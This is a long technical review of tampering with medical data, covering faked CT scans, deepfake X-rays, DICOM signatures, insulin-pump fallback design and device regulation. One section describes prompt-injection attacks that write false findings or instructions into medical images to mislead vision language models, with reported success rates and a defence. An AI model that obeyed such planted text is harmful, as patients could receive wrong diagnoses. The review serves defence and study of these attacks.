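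In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe a test they ran with a hospital's permission. They hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the image archive and intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. Their abstract says they also manipulated scans at the hospital, but their account of the test describes only the interception. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals don't usually encrypt this traffic.

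To alter the scans, they trained one neural network to add lung nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous, and another to remove them. The program cuts a small block out of the scan, fills in its centre to fit the surrounding tissue and pastes it back, changing well under 0.1% of the scan.

Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer-detection program examined 80 lung scans from a public collection. The radiologists didn't know that anyone had altered 60 of the scans.

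| Scans | Radiologists (three readings of each scan) | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings | Reported cancer in all 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Missed it in 81 of 90 readings | Missed it in 26 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | Found it in 29 of 30 readings | Found it in all 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | Correct in all 30 readings | Correct in all 10 |

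The paper's claim that the software was completely fooled is slightly too strong, since the software still found cancer in four of the scans meant to look healthy. The radiologists were clearly competent, because they made only one mistake on the genuine scans.

Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. In a second trial of 20 scans, it still worked 70% of the time for added cancers and 90% for removed ones, according to the results section, though the introduction gives 60% and 87%. This trial had only five scans of each altered kind, so a single reading changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. A cruder attack, which pasted in a ready-made nodule, failed. One radiologist spotted all ten of those fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

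The harm that would follow is less certain. The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A commenter on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that a hospital would scan the patient again before radiation treatment, usually on a different machine, and discover that the tumour was fake. The commenter was more worried about removed tumours, because treatment could come late even if symptoms led to more tests. That worry seems right, especially for lung cancer, which often causes no symptoms early on.

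### Can people or software spot the fakes?

Faking an image has become easier since 2019. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, report that image-editing programs that follow written instructions can now add or remove signs of disease in real scans. Their collection of about 90,000 images covers 19 conditions. Other programs can generate a whole image without starting from a real scan.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half generated. Before anyone told them about the fakes, only seven noticed that something was wrong, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once all the radiologists knew, they correctly classified 75% of images in the set with fakes made by ChatGPT and 70% in a set of chest X-rays, where guessing would give about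 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better. Four language models scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT set, and the model that had made the fakes missed some of them.

Specialised detectors do better, but they tend to learn the traces left by the generators in their training data. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that earlier methods failed against images from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and presents a detector that outperformed human experts. *CTForensics* (2026) provides 75,990 CT images from ten generators so that researchers can test detectors on kinds of fakes the detectors weren't trained on.

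*HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether a detector trained on CT scans altered by one generator could identify scans altered by others. The detector's AUC averaged 92.0, compared with 82.9 for the best competing method, and ranged from 84.2 to 99.3 depending on the generators. An AUC of 92.0 means that, given one altered and one genuine scan, the detector rates the altered one as more suspicious 92% of the time. The detector also marks suspicious areas, and its strongest mark fell inside the altered area 70.6% of the time.

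This is good progress, but all the scans came from one public collection of lung images, and Pontorno and colleagues say that testing is still needed on scans from other hospitals, scanners and parts of the body. An attacker can also switch to a newer generator. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, because any change to the signed data invalidates it, whatever tool made the change.

### Signatures, watermarks and scanner noise

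The DICOM standard had already included digital signatures for years when Schneier (2019), in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, doubted that the medical device industry had thought about data integrity at all. The problem was that hardly anyone used the signatures.

To sign a DICOM image, software computes a hash of chosen parts of the file, encrypts the hash with a private key, and stores the signature in the file. (The standard calls this hash a MAC, although it involves no shared key.) The basic version in DICOM (2026) doesn't specify which parts to sign. If a hospital signs only the picture, someone could change the patient's name without breaking the signature. The basic version also allows MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. Altering an existing scan to match a given MD5 hash is much harder, but there is no good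 reason to use MD5 in a new system.

Two other signatures serve narrower purposes. A creator signature lets anyone check that the image hasn't changed since the device made it, but DICOM (2024) doesn't require manufacturers to add one. An authorization signature, described in DICOM (2026), shows that the image is the one a technician or doctor approved. If an attacker alters the image before that person sees it, the authorization signature will protect the altered version. The scanner therefore has to sign the image before it enters the network.

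A signature survives copying, storage and transfer as long as the signed data stay exactly the same. Adjusting the brightness on a viewing screen leaves the signature valid because the file doesn't change. Cropping the image or using compression that discards detail breaks it. An attacker can also delete the signature. Because signatures are optional, there is no way to tell whether an unsigned scan in an archive ever had one, unless the archive requires every scan from that scanner to be signed.

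Mirsky and colleagues call signing at the scanner the best way to detect their attack. Some archive suppliers offered the feature, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. One reason, according to the 2007 article *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, is that hospitals lacked a shared system of certificates for checking one another's signatures. The article adds that it is awkward to collect signatures from several doctors who contribute to one report. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 research review by Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, still lists signatures among the building blocks of a secure archive.

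A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the picture, so it remains even if someone copies the picture into a new file. Designers have to choose which changes it should survive. A fragile watermark breaks wherever someone edits the image, which reveals the altered area, but ordinary compression may break it too. A robust watermark survives compression and cropping, and can help identify an image that has lost its signature. But it may also survive the insertion of a small tumour, because nearly all the scan stays the same. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, possibly because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. RSNA's release on the X-ray study nevertheless recommends invisible watermarks, along with signatures that identify the technologist who took the image.

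The third approach, checking an image's noise, requires no preparation, so in principle it also works on old images. Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a characteristic noise pattern in its pictures. Edited areas often lack that pattern, which forensic experts use to detect changes in ordinary photographs. Mirsky and colleagues tried one such method on their altered CT scans, and it didn't work. A CT scanner calculates its image from many X-ray measurements, and this calculation changes the noise. The program they used to alter the scans also adds artificial noise that imitates the rest of the scan. A method designed for CT might do better, but for now scanner noise is a research topic, and hospitals can't rely on it.

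### Misleading text inside an image

If a vision language model reads the image, an attacker may be able to mislead it by writing a false finding or an instruction on the image, without faking a tumour. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports that hidden or visible instructions succeeded in 32% of attempts on ultrasound and endoscopy images, 49% on MRI, 58% on CT and 61% on tissue slides, averaged over the models tested.

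A 2026 preprint tested four models for the same weakness in dental X-rays, using 270 images and adding text in four ways, including large overlays and imitations of a dentist's notes. Its statistical analysis implies that overlays succeeded about two times in three against GPT-4o, but less than one time in ten against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even without an attack, none of the models read the X-rays well. Three of them called every X-ray abnormal, including the roughly 25 normal ones.

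The preprint also tests a defence that its authors call provenance-aware:

1. It looks for text in the image.
2. It scores how much the text resembles an instruction.
3. If the score is high, it asks the model for two answers, one with the text painted over and one with the original image.
4. If the answers conflict, it can withhold the result and refer the image to a person.

The defence found text in 85% of the attacked images. It also found text in 53% of the clean ones, since X-rays often carry ordinary labels. It never triggered a second answer on a clean image, which is good because dentists would soon stop using a defence that interrupted them over every label. However, it triggered a second answer on only about 57% of the attacked images, so the rest went through without the comparison.

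The name "provenance-aware" overstates what this defence does, because it judges text by its wording and has no record of who added it. It therefore has little basis for catching an attacker who writes "no abnormality detected" in the style of a normal dental note. A signature made by the X-ray machine would expose any text added afterwards, however innocent it looked. It wouldn't expose text that was already there when the machine took the image, such as text on a marker placed next to the patient. A model should therefore treat any text in an image as untrusted. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same concern, testing ten models on 600 brain MRI studies with visible and nearly invisible text.

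## What an automated system should do with a doubtful reading

When a check raises doubts about a glucose reading, the pump still has to set an insulin dose for the next five minutes, even if that dose is zero. Rejecting the reading is therefore a medical decision as well as a security measure. Insulet, the maker of the Omnipod 5 pump, warns in its user guide that a prolonged suspension of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis or death. A pump that stops dosing because of doubtful readings exposes the wearer to that danger, even if every reading was genuine.

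Two trials of the Control-IQ system suggest how much glucose control people lose when automation stops but the pump keeps running. Tandem Diabetes Care reports that in a trial with 168 participants, those with automated dosing had their glucose in range 76.1% of the time between midnight and 6 am. Those who used a pump and sensor without automation were in range 58.5% of the time, about an hour less each night. In a second trial, with 101 participants, the figures were 80% and 54%. The people without automation could still see their sensor readings, so someone whose sensor has failed may do worse.

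### Six possible responses

The patient in the earlier dosing example has a target of 110 mg/dL and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. A model predicts a glucose of 140 mg/dL, but the sensor reports 220. The system has six basic options.

| Response | Correction dose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reading | 2.2 units | 1.6 units too much if the true value is 140 |
| Give the reading less weight | 1.0 unit, at a weight of one quarter | A false reading still has some effect |
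| Use the model's estimate | 0.6 units | The estimate gets worse with time |
| Ask for a second measurement | None until the result arrives | Someone has to be awake and have a meter |
| Enter fallback mode | None, only background insulin | High glucose goes uncorrected |
| Call a person | Whatever that person decides | The person may be asleep or busy |

The dose of 1.0 unit is based on an estimate of 160, a weighted average of the sensor reading and the model's prediction (0.25 × 220 + 0.75 × 140). Averaging protects well against a single false reading but less well against a series. If the model starts each prediction from the last average and expects no change, an attacker who keeps sending readings of 220 raises the estimate from 160 to 175, then 186, then 195. After 20 minutes, the estimate has moved most of the way from 140 to 220.

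A system can also combine responses, for example by dosing from the model's estimate while it asks the wearer for a blood test.

### When to stop trusting a reading

Let p be the probability that a reading is false, A the cost of acting on a false reading, and F the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting on the reading has an expected cost of pA, and ignoring it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Falling back is the better choice when

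pA > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (A + F)

If A is 20 and F is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The system should then fall back even if the reading is 95% likely to be genuine.

To apply this rule, the system needs an estimate of the probability that a flagged reading is false. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches 99% of false readings and wrongly flags 0.1% of true ones. Out of a million readings, 100 are false, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 true ones. The probability that a flagged reading is false is therefore 99 / 1,099, or about 9%.

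A flagged reading has about a 9% chance of being bad. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so the system should fall back, even though ten out of eleven alarms are false. Acting on the reading would lead to an average loss of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, compared with 0.91 for falling back.

Whether the system should use a doubtful reading depends heavily on how common false readings are. If only one reading in 100,000 were false, a reading that triggered an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being false, and the system should use it. The decision changes when roughly one reading in 20,000 is false. Nobody knows how often attacks cause false readings, but the rate also includes false readings caused by sensor faults.

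The values of 20 for A and 1 for F are only illustrative, and the real ones change with the time and the patient. An hour or two on background insulin does little harm, but the harm grows the longer it lasts. If F grew from 1 to 5 during a long fallback, the threshold would rise to 20%, and a 9% suspicion would no longer justify staying in fallback. A is higher for someone who can't feel when their glucose is low, or who is asleep.

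For a very low reading, ignoring a true reading can do more harm than acting on a false one. Acting on a reading of 50 means suspending insulin for a while. Ignoring it could mean giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low. With A at 1 and F at 20, the threshold is 95%, so the system should act on a low reading unless it is more than 95% likely to be false. Using a single threshold for all doubtful readings would therefore be a poor design.

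The formula also leaves out the harm of falling back when the reading is false, although the patient loses automated dosing in that case too. If falling back always does harm F, the threshold becomes F / A, or 5%, which hardly changes the example.

### What current insulin systems do

AID systems already have fallback modes for missing readings, and a system with stricter checks could treat a rejected reading as a missing one. The table is based on the manufacturers' guides and a comparison by ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators.

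| System | Insulin without readings | Time limit | How automation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | The lower of two background rates | None | When readings return |
| Control-IQ | The programmed background rate, up to 3 units an hour | None | When readings return |
| MiniMed 780G | A rate based on past delivery | 4 hours, then manual mode | After a blood test |
| iLet | A rate based on past needs, plus doses based on blood tests | 72 hours, then no insulin | When the sensor works again |

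Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ both wait 20 minutes without a reading. Omnipod 5 then uses the lower of the background rate the wearer programmed and the rate the algorithm has learned, repeating the comparison every five minutes. If the algorithm had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, the pause can last an hour in total. This is a sensible compromise because a recent low reading justifies a short pause but becomes weaker evidence as it ages.

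MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* gives the MiniMed 780G's limit as four hours. The older 770G switched to manual mode after only 90 minutes, according to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*. Either limit can run out while the wearer sleeps, but manual mode still delivers their programmed background insulin.

The iLet has no manual mode because its users never program any rates. Beta Bionics' *Patient Success Worksheet* explains that users who lose their sensor readings must enter a blood test every hour during their first week, and every four hours after that. If a new user doesn't respond within an hour of an alert, the pump stops dosing. A new user who slept through a midnight alert until seven would go six hours without insulin, which is long enough to be dangerous because pumps use only fast-acting insulin. The worksheet tells users to always have a spare sensor.

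Some systems also react to readings that arrive but don't make sense. Omnipod 5 raises a "Check blood glucose" alarm if pausing insulin or delivering the maximum allowed has had little effect on the readings. The MiniMed 780G prompts the user for a blood test after delivering insulin at its maximum rate for seven hours. These are simple versions of the check, described earlier, of whether the readings respond to the system's insulin. They can detect a faulty sensor, a leaking pump or a sensor on the wrong person, but only after the system has used the readings to set doses for some time.

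Isolated rejections should do little harm. Control-IQ needs three of the last four readings to predict glucose and adjust insulin properly, so losing one makes no difference. If a check wrongly rejected 0.1% of readings at random, two of the last four would be missing less than once a year. At 5%, that would happen about four times a day.

### Denying treatment by causing rejections

Strict checks give attackers another option. An attacker who can't forge a valid message may still be able to block genuine ones without the key, by jamming the radio link or corrupting each message so that its tag no longer matches. Interference at the electrode could also set off a detector often enough that the system discards every reading.

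The harm an attacker can do through interference depends on the fallback mode. An Omnipod 5 wearer would still receive background insulin and could take doses for meals, so an attacker would have to keep up the interference for hours to do much harm. An iLet user who slept through the alerts would be in far more danger. The fallback mode can therefore matter more to the patient's safety than the strength of the cryptography.

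An attacker who can forge low readings can achieve the same result. According to Beta Bionics' clinician guide, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System*, the pump can suspend insulin indefinitely while the sensor's readings stay low. This is medically sound because insulin could kill a patient whose glucose really was that low, but the pump then needs another way to end a false suspension. Requesting a blood test, as the Omnipod 5 does, is better than restarting insulin on a timer without new evidence.

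Repeated rejections can also enable a worse attack. Niu and Lam point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger alerts until users ignore the security monitoring or turn it off. Forged readings could then get through.

The fallback mode's inputs also need protection. According to the iLet's regulatory description, in a copy published by Innolitics, the software treats blood test results entered by the user as sensor data and may give insulin in response. A typed number carries no signature, so an abusive partner who could unlock the pump could enter a false reading of 300. Accepting results only from a paired meter that signs them would prevent false typed entries, but a patient whose meter broke could not enter a reading. Allowing typed values with a lower dose limit might be a reasonable compromise.

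A designer can make denial of service harder without loosening the checks. The receiver should discard a bad message and keep listening for a good one, because locking out the sensor after a few failures would let an attacker block it by sending a few bad messages. The receiver should also record authentication failures separately from lost signals. It gets no messages from a sensor that is out of range, so a long run of invalid ones suggests interference.

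### Rebuilding the missing readings

Another approach is to work out what the true readings would have been. *KnowSafe* (2023) presents a system that does this when the patient doesn't respond to an alert:

1. It detects the false readings with a cumulative sum like the one described earlier.
2. It goes back to earlier readings that it still trusts.
3. It reconstructs the patient's current state from them.
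4. It uses the reconstructed state to choose insulin doses that reduce the danger.

The hard part is choosing how far back to go. In the earlier example of a sensor that read 9 mg/dL above each prediction, the alarm came after 35 minutes. A system that went back only ten minutes would rebuild the patient's state from false readings. Going back further avoids this but makes the estimate less certain. Suppose each five-minute prediction adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL. After n predictions, the standard deviation of the total error is

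5 × √n

This gives an error of 10 mg/dL after 20 minutes, 17 after an hour and 35 after four hours. By then, the true value could easily be 70 mg/dL higher or lower than the estimate. Real errors may grow more slowly, because glucose tends to settle when nothing disturbs it, or much faster after an unrecorded meal. Reconstruction is useful for short gaps, but it can't replace a sensor for a whole night.

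*KnowSafe* simulated two attacks designed to avoid detection. One changed the readings as much as possible, but could continue for only a few dosing decisions before the detector would have caught it. The other made small changes over a long period, which didn't alter the doses enough to endanger the patient. The second result may not hold for the reinforcement-learning controller that Chang and colleagues attacked, or for a steadily growing drift like the one described earlier.

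A separate safety monitor that checks each dose isn't enough by itself. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) acknowledges that false sensor data can affect the monitor as well as the controller, and suggests adding separate sensor checks. For the same reason, the recovery system has to store its trusted readings where the attacker can't change them.

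### Labels for AI agents that sort alerts

In remote monitoring, the decision is usually whether to tell a clinician about an abnormal reading. Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, describe a system that tries to filter out false alarms by keeping track of where each piece of information came from. It gives every value one of four tags:

- device-verified, for a sensor reading with a quality flag
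- patient-reported, for activities or symptoms that the patient describes
- record-derived, for diagnoses, medicines and usual values from the health record
- inferred, for anything that a language model has generated

One component looks for abnormal values, and another sends each alert to one or more of six specialist agents. These cover loose probes, movement, fast heart rates, slow heart rates, the lung disease COPD, and changes during sleep. A final agent combines their outputs and decides whether to suppress the alert or pass it to staff. The system can't use inferred values to suppress an alert unless a person confirms them.

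Suppose an oximeter reports a blood oxygen level of 88%. For a patient with COPD, the system accepts 86% or more, so it could suppress the alert. For a patient without a long-term oxygen problem, anything below 94% needs evaluation. The system can use a COPD diagnosis from the health record, but not one that a language model has only guessed, because an invented diagnosis could hide a real emergency.

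The test used 98 simulated cases, all of them false alarms. The system suppressed 82 and wrongly passed 16 to staff. It suppressed 56 of the 57 cases handled by a single specialist, but only 26 of the 41 in which it had to resolve a conflict or an overlap between specialists. In seven of the 16 errors, the monitoring platform had raised a general warning without giving a cause.

These figures don't measure safety. The test included no real emergencies, so a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 98 out of 98. The researchers also generated the test cases from the same list of false-alarm types that the system was built to handle. They acknowledge this circularity and plan a test on 200 real cases from the UK's National Health Service.

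It is also unclear how much a language model contributed. The paper describes every component as following fixed rules but also mentions prompts and model settings for the specialist agents. The published code leaves out the clinical rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test in full.

The "device-verified" tag is weaker than its name suggests. Misro and colleagues define it by the presence of a quality flag and describe no supporting signature, key or attestation. A forged reading with an "ok" flag would meet the definition. The tag records what kind of source a value is supposed to have, much like the device labels in Gerlach and Fischer's gateway, which also rejects stale values.

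A false flag for a loose probe or movement could be more dangerous than a false reading, because the system treats these flags as reasons to suppress an alert. An attacker who added one to a genuine reading of 80% might stop staff from hearing about it. The sensor should sign the flag together with the reading, and the system should give the "device-verified" tag only after checking that signature.

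When a probe may be loose, the easiest response is often to ask the patient to put it back on and measure again. The researchers count it as a strength that the system left no case undecided, but a system that can only suppress or escalate can't request a new measurement.

### Handing the decision to a person

People respond badly to frequent false alarms. Misro and colleagues cite research in which 74% to 99% of patient monitor alarms required no action, and another study in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of software alerts in some settings. Their abstract applies the 74% to 99% range to NHS remote monitoring, but their sources for that range date from 2012 and 2014, and one is a study of intensive care. For implanted heart monitors that report remotely, they cite a lower figure of 59.7%.

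Alarms from insulin systems aren't very reliable either. Control-IQ can warn the wearer when it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL within 15 minutes. In the two trials, 57% and 50% of these warnings were false, and the system missed 41% and 54% of actual lows. Some of the warnings counted as false may have been correct, with the low prevented because the wearer ate something or the pump cut insulin in time, but that doesn't explain the missed lows.

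A pump can reasonably fall back to background insulin when an alarm is 91% likely to be false, because a few minutes of background insulin do little harm. Waking the wearer is more disruptive. With false alarms on 0.1% of readings, a wearer who sleeps eight hours a night would have about 35 of them a year while asleep. It makes more sense for the pump to fall back silently at first and wake the wearer only if the problem continues or glucose was already near a dangerous level.

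Omnipod 5's main alarm for missing readings starts after an hour, repeats every 15 minutes until the wearer acknowledges it, and then every hour until readings return. On the 780G, alerts for a lost sensor signal or a required blood test may escalate to a siren if the wearer doesn't clear them, according to MiniMed.

Acknowledging an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has dealt with it. On newer versions of Omnipod 5, a half-asleep wearer can end the restricted mode that follows a "Check blood glucose" alarm by acknowledging it, without doing a blood test. The 780G requires a blood test before automation resumes, which is safer when the sensor is wrong but adds a burden when the reading was accurate. For an alarm that suggests false readings, the stricter rule seems better, provided that background insulin continues in the meantime.

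A clinic that follows 1,000 patients who each send four readings a day will get 40 false alarms daily if the false-alarm rate is 1%. Staff can deal with each one faster if the alert includes the last trusted reading, the reason for the doubt and what the device is doing in the meantime. Unlike "Data error", an alert such as "Sensor signature invalid for 30 minutes, last trusted glucose 140 and falling, background insulin only" gives a nurse a reason to call the patient and ask for a blood test.

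## What regulators require of sensor data in medical devices

A manufacturer decides which checks its insulin pump runs on a glucose reading and what the pump does when a check fails. Regulators in the United States and the European Union limit those decisions. Binding US rules require the parts of an insulin system to exchange data securely, but they don't define "secure". The US document that covers false glucose readings is nonbinding guidance.

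### US law and US advice

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts Bluetooth or a USB port as the ability to connect to the internet, so a glucose sensor that sends its readings only to a nearby phone qualifies.

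The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must fix the most dangerous flaws as soon as possible and others on a regular schedule. None of these requirements mentions authentication, data integrity or sensors.

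The FDA gives the details in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match new rules on quality management. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still described it as the latest version in June 2026. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

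The guidance advises manufacturers to provide a way to verify data that could harm a patient "if spoofed or otherwise modified", for example data sent between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. It recommends nonces and similar measures against replay attacks. It warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that catch accidental errors but don't stop an attacker. It also advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages.

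The FDA advises that breaking into one device shouldn't reveal the keys of others, which rules out storing a master key in every sensor. Serial numbers shouldn't serve as keys either, because patients may disclose them, for example during a recall. The FDA adds that security controls should not be intended to stop users from accessing their own data, which supports patients who want to read their own sensors.

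The guidance also distinguishes the integrity of data from its accuracy. It states that cryptographic authentication does "not verify data validity", so a device should also check, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. Such a check would reject a glucose reading of 900 mg/dL but accept a false reading of 170 mg/dL. The guidance treats electromagnetic compatibility separately from cybersecurity and doesn't discuss signal injection at the sensor.

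The FDA holds that manufacturers can't judge from past incidents how likely an attack is, so they should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that attacks are too rare to matter. The approach is sensible for insulin systems, because the lack of recorded attacks proves little.

The FDA's guidance is nonbinding, but a manufacturer that departs from it still has to persuade the agency to accept its approach. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate further data, the agency would probably refuse to clear the product.

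### Binding rules for the sensor, controller and pump

Separate federal regulations cover the glucose monitor, pump and controller in an automated insulin system. The FDA wrote each one when it classified the first product of its kind: the Dexcom G6 monitor in 2018, and Tandem's t:slim X2 pump and Control-IQ controller in 2019. Later products must meet the same "special controls" to use the simpler route to market. Otherwise they fall into the highest risk class by default.

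| Part | Regulation | Main wording on security |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | "a detailed strategy to ensure secure and reliable means of iCGM data transmission" |
| Dosing controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | "Secure authentication (pairing) to connected devices" |
| Pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 | "Secure authentication (pairing) to external devices" |

The monitor's rule is far more specific about accuracy than about security. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets eleven numerical limits for adults. For readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, for example, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% fall within 15% of a blood test result. The manufacturer must also test the sensor with drugs and other substances that could interfere, and check its products during manufacturing and before release, the stage where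 the faulty-sensor recall began. The rule addresses security only in the phrase shown in the table. The same sentence requires "real-time" readings but doesn't require the receiver to check how old a reading is.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the controller to authenticate the devices it connects to, exchange data securely and accurately, and keep operating safely if it receives values outside the specified bounds. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) has similar requirements for the pump. Both rules also require safe treatment when the connection fails, which makes some kind of fallback mode compulsory. The pump rule suggests returning to a preprogrammed rate. Neither rule specifies what to do with a reading that arrives but looks false. The pump rule was still in the federal code in July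 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*.

None of the three rules mentions spoofing or replay. A neighbouring rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, is slightly more explicit. It requires "data integrity checks" in software that helps health professionals adjust pump settings. This software must not be used for automated dosing, so the wording is stronger where a professional can question the result than where a pump acts on it directly.

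### When three companies make the parts

When different companies make the sensor, the controller app and the pump, each must satisfy the FDA about its own part before sale. The sensor's maker must explain how the sensor transmits readings securely. The controller's maker must show more than the other two. It must specify which sensors and pumps can connect, explain how it will ensure that they meet those specifications, and have a process for validating that the other companies have implemented its interface correctly.

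During use, the controller authenticates the sensor, and the pump authenticates the controller. No rule requires proof to the pump that the reading behind a dose was authentic, such as a sensor signature the pump could check. If malware on the phone changes a reading from 130 to 170 after the app has checked it, the correction dose in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 1.2 units. The pump delivers the insulin because the command is properly authenticated.

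The rules limit where readings can come from. A controller may use only monitors cleared under the first regulation, unless the FDA accepts another type. Even that clearance may not be enough, because the FDA has a category under the same regulation for monitors not intended for automated dosing. The route a reading takes to the controller can matter too. Dexcom's interface for sharing G7 readings through the cloud isn't intended for automated insulin systems, according to a regulatory summary by Innolitics. This would exclude a path like the open cloud store that Munro described.

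After an overdose, each company might be able to show that its own part worked as specified. The FDA anticipates such disputes by requiring the controller to record its commands, the replies, malfunctions, alarms, and connections made or lost. The pump must keep a similar record and log all the insulin it delivers. But neither record has to include glucose readings, their authentication tags, or failed authentication attempts. An investigator could therefore learn that the controller ordered 1.2 units but not which reading it used. Manufacturers can record more than the minimum, and the 2026 guidance recommends logging security events.

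The controller's maker must also have a plan for dividing complaints, injury reports and investigations among the companies, but the regulation doesn't specify which company should do what. Section 524B doesn't settle the question either. It covers "related systems", but it is unclear whether these include another company's sensor, because the FDA's examples are elements that the manufacturer controls, such as its update servers. The FDA's guidance does advise manufacturers to assess the risks of the whole system.

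### Why "secure" has no definition

Bellon and colleagues criticised the pump rule for leaving the word "secure" undefined. They want explicit requirements that would give all manufacturers "a common starting ground of minimum security". Under the present wording, two companies can both promise secure pairing and mean very different things, and patients cannot compare them because manufacturers publish so little.

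The guidance indicates that the FDA avoids fixed technical rules because protection that works today may weaken as attackers develop new methods, and because devices need different amounts of it. For example, a simple thermometer needs few controls when it has no connections, but many more when it is part of a safety-critical control loop. The FDA does recommend encryption that meets current standards from NIST, the US standards institute, or is equally strong, and that should stay strong for the device's whole service life. The FDA can revise this recommendation more easily than a regulation.

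There is good reason not to write a specific algorithm into law, because algorithms can become outdated. The DICOM imaging standard illustrates the problem, as its basic signature still allows the outdated MD5 hash. A rule can instead specify the required result, as the accuracy limits for glucose monitors already do. They state how close a reading must be to a blood test and leave the sensor's chemistry to the manufacturer. A security rule could similarly require a controller to reject any reading that has been altered, comes from an unpaired sensor, or is older than a stated limit. A laboratory could test all three requirements, and the manufacturer could still choose the cipher.

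### European rules

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since May 2021 and is binding. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to protect devices "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. This is weaker than Niu and Lam's summary of the annex, which says that devices must not fail because of an attack. The regulation doesn't mention false sensor readings. Shining a laser at a sensor may not count as access to the device, although the manufacturer's general duty to control risks could still cover the attack.

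When a product combines parts from several companies, the EU regulation requires the whole combination to be safe, including the connections. This duty is broader than authenticating each link, but the regulation doesn't specify which company must check a sensor reading. The EU's cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16, isn't binding, and Niu and Lam find it less specific than the FDA's about how to implement the requirements.

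Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names some attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The second category fits small, calculated changes that can mislead a neural network. It fits an ordinary false sensor reading less well, because a model that responds to a false reading as it would to a real one hasn't itself made an error. The article's general requirement to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities might still apply. A controller that follows fixed equations may not count as AI under the Act.

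Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 doesn't yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026.

### Independent testing under DTSec and IEEE 2621

The US and the EU both expect manufacturers to work out which attacks their products face. Regulators review the result, but Niu and Lam point out that the guidelines have no formal system for independently assessing whether a product can resist an attack. The FDA asks manufacturers to report how independent their security testers were from the developers. It says outside testers may be necessary in some cases, so a company's own staff can often do the testing.

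The Diabetes Technology Society, a US nonprofit, created DTSec to fill this gap. It published the standard in 2016, and the engineering organisation IEEE developed it into the IEEE 2621 series, published in 2022. The approach comes from Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of computer products:

1. A protection profile lists the threats to a type of device and the security it needs.
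2. The manufacturer explains how its own product meets those requirements.
3. An independent laboratory checks that explanation against the product and tries to break in.
4. If the product passes, the manufacturer can obtain a certificate.

This gives "secure" a meaning an outsider can test. But certification is voluntary, and a certificate covers the product as the laboratory examined it. If a system's parts came from three companies, certifying the sensor wouldn't show that the controller app checks the sensor's messages properly, so someone would have to test the parts together.

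Bird and colleagues built a test rig that runs a sensor and a dosing algorithm together, and they suggest that regulators could use it to evaluate systems before and during clinical trials. A regulator could feed the same false readings to every system and measure how much extra insulin each one gave. The rig would first need more virtual patients and real pumps.

### Devices that predate the rules

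Section 524B applies when a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise a device, so it doesn't automatically cover a pump that the FDA authorised in 2020 and a patient still wears. If the manufacturer later changes the pump enough to need a new application, the section applies to that application. The FDA expects full cybersecurity documents for a change to the encryption. It accepts much less for a change of material, but still expects the manufacturer to say whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities.

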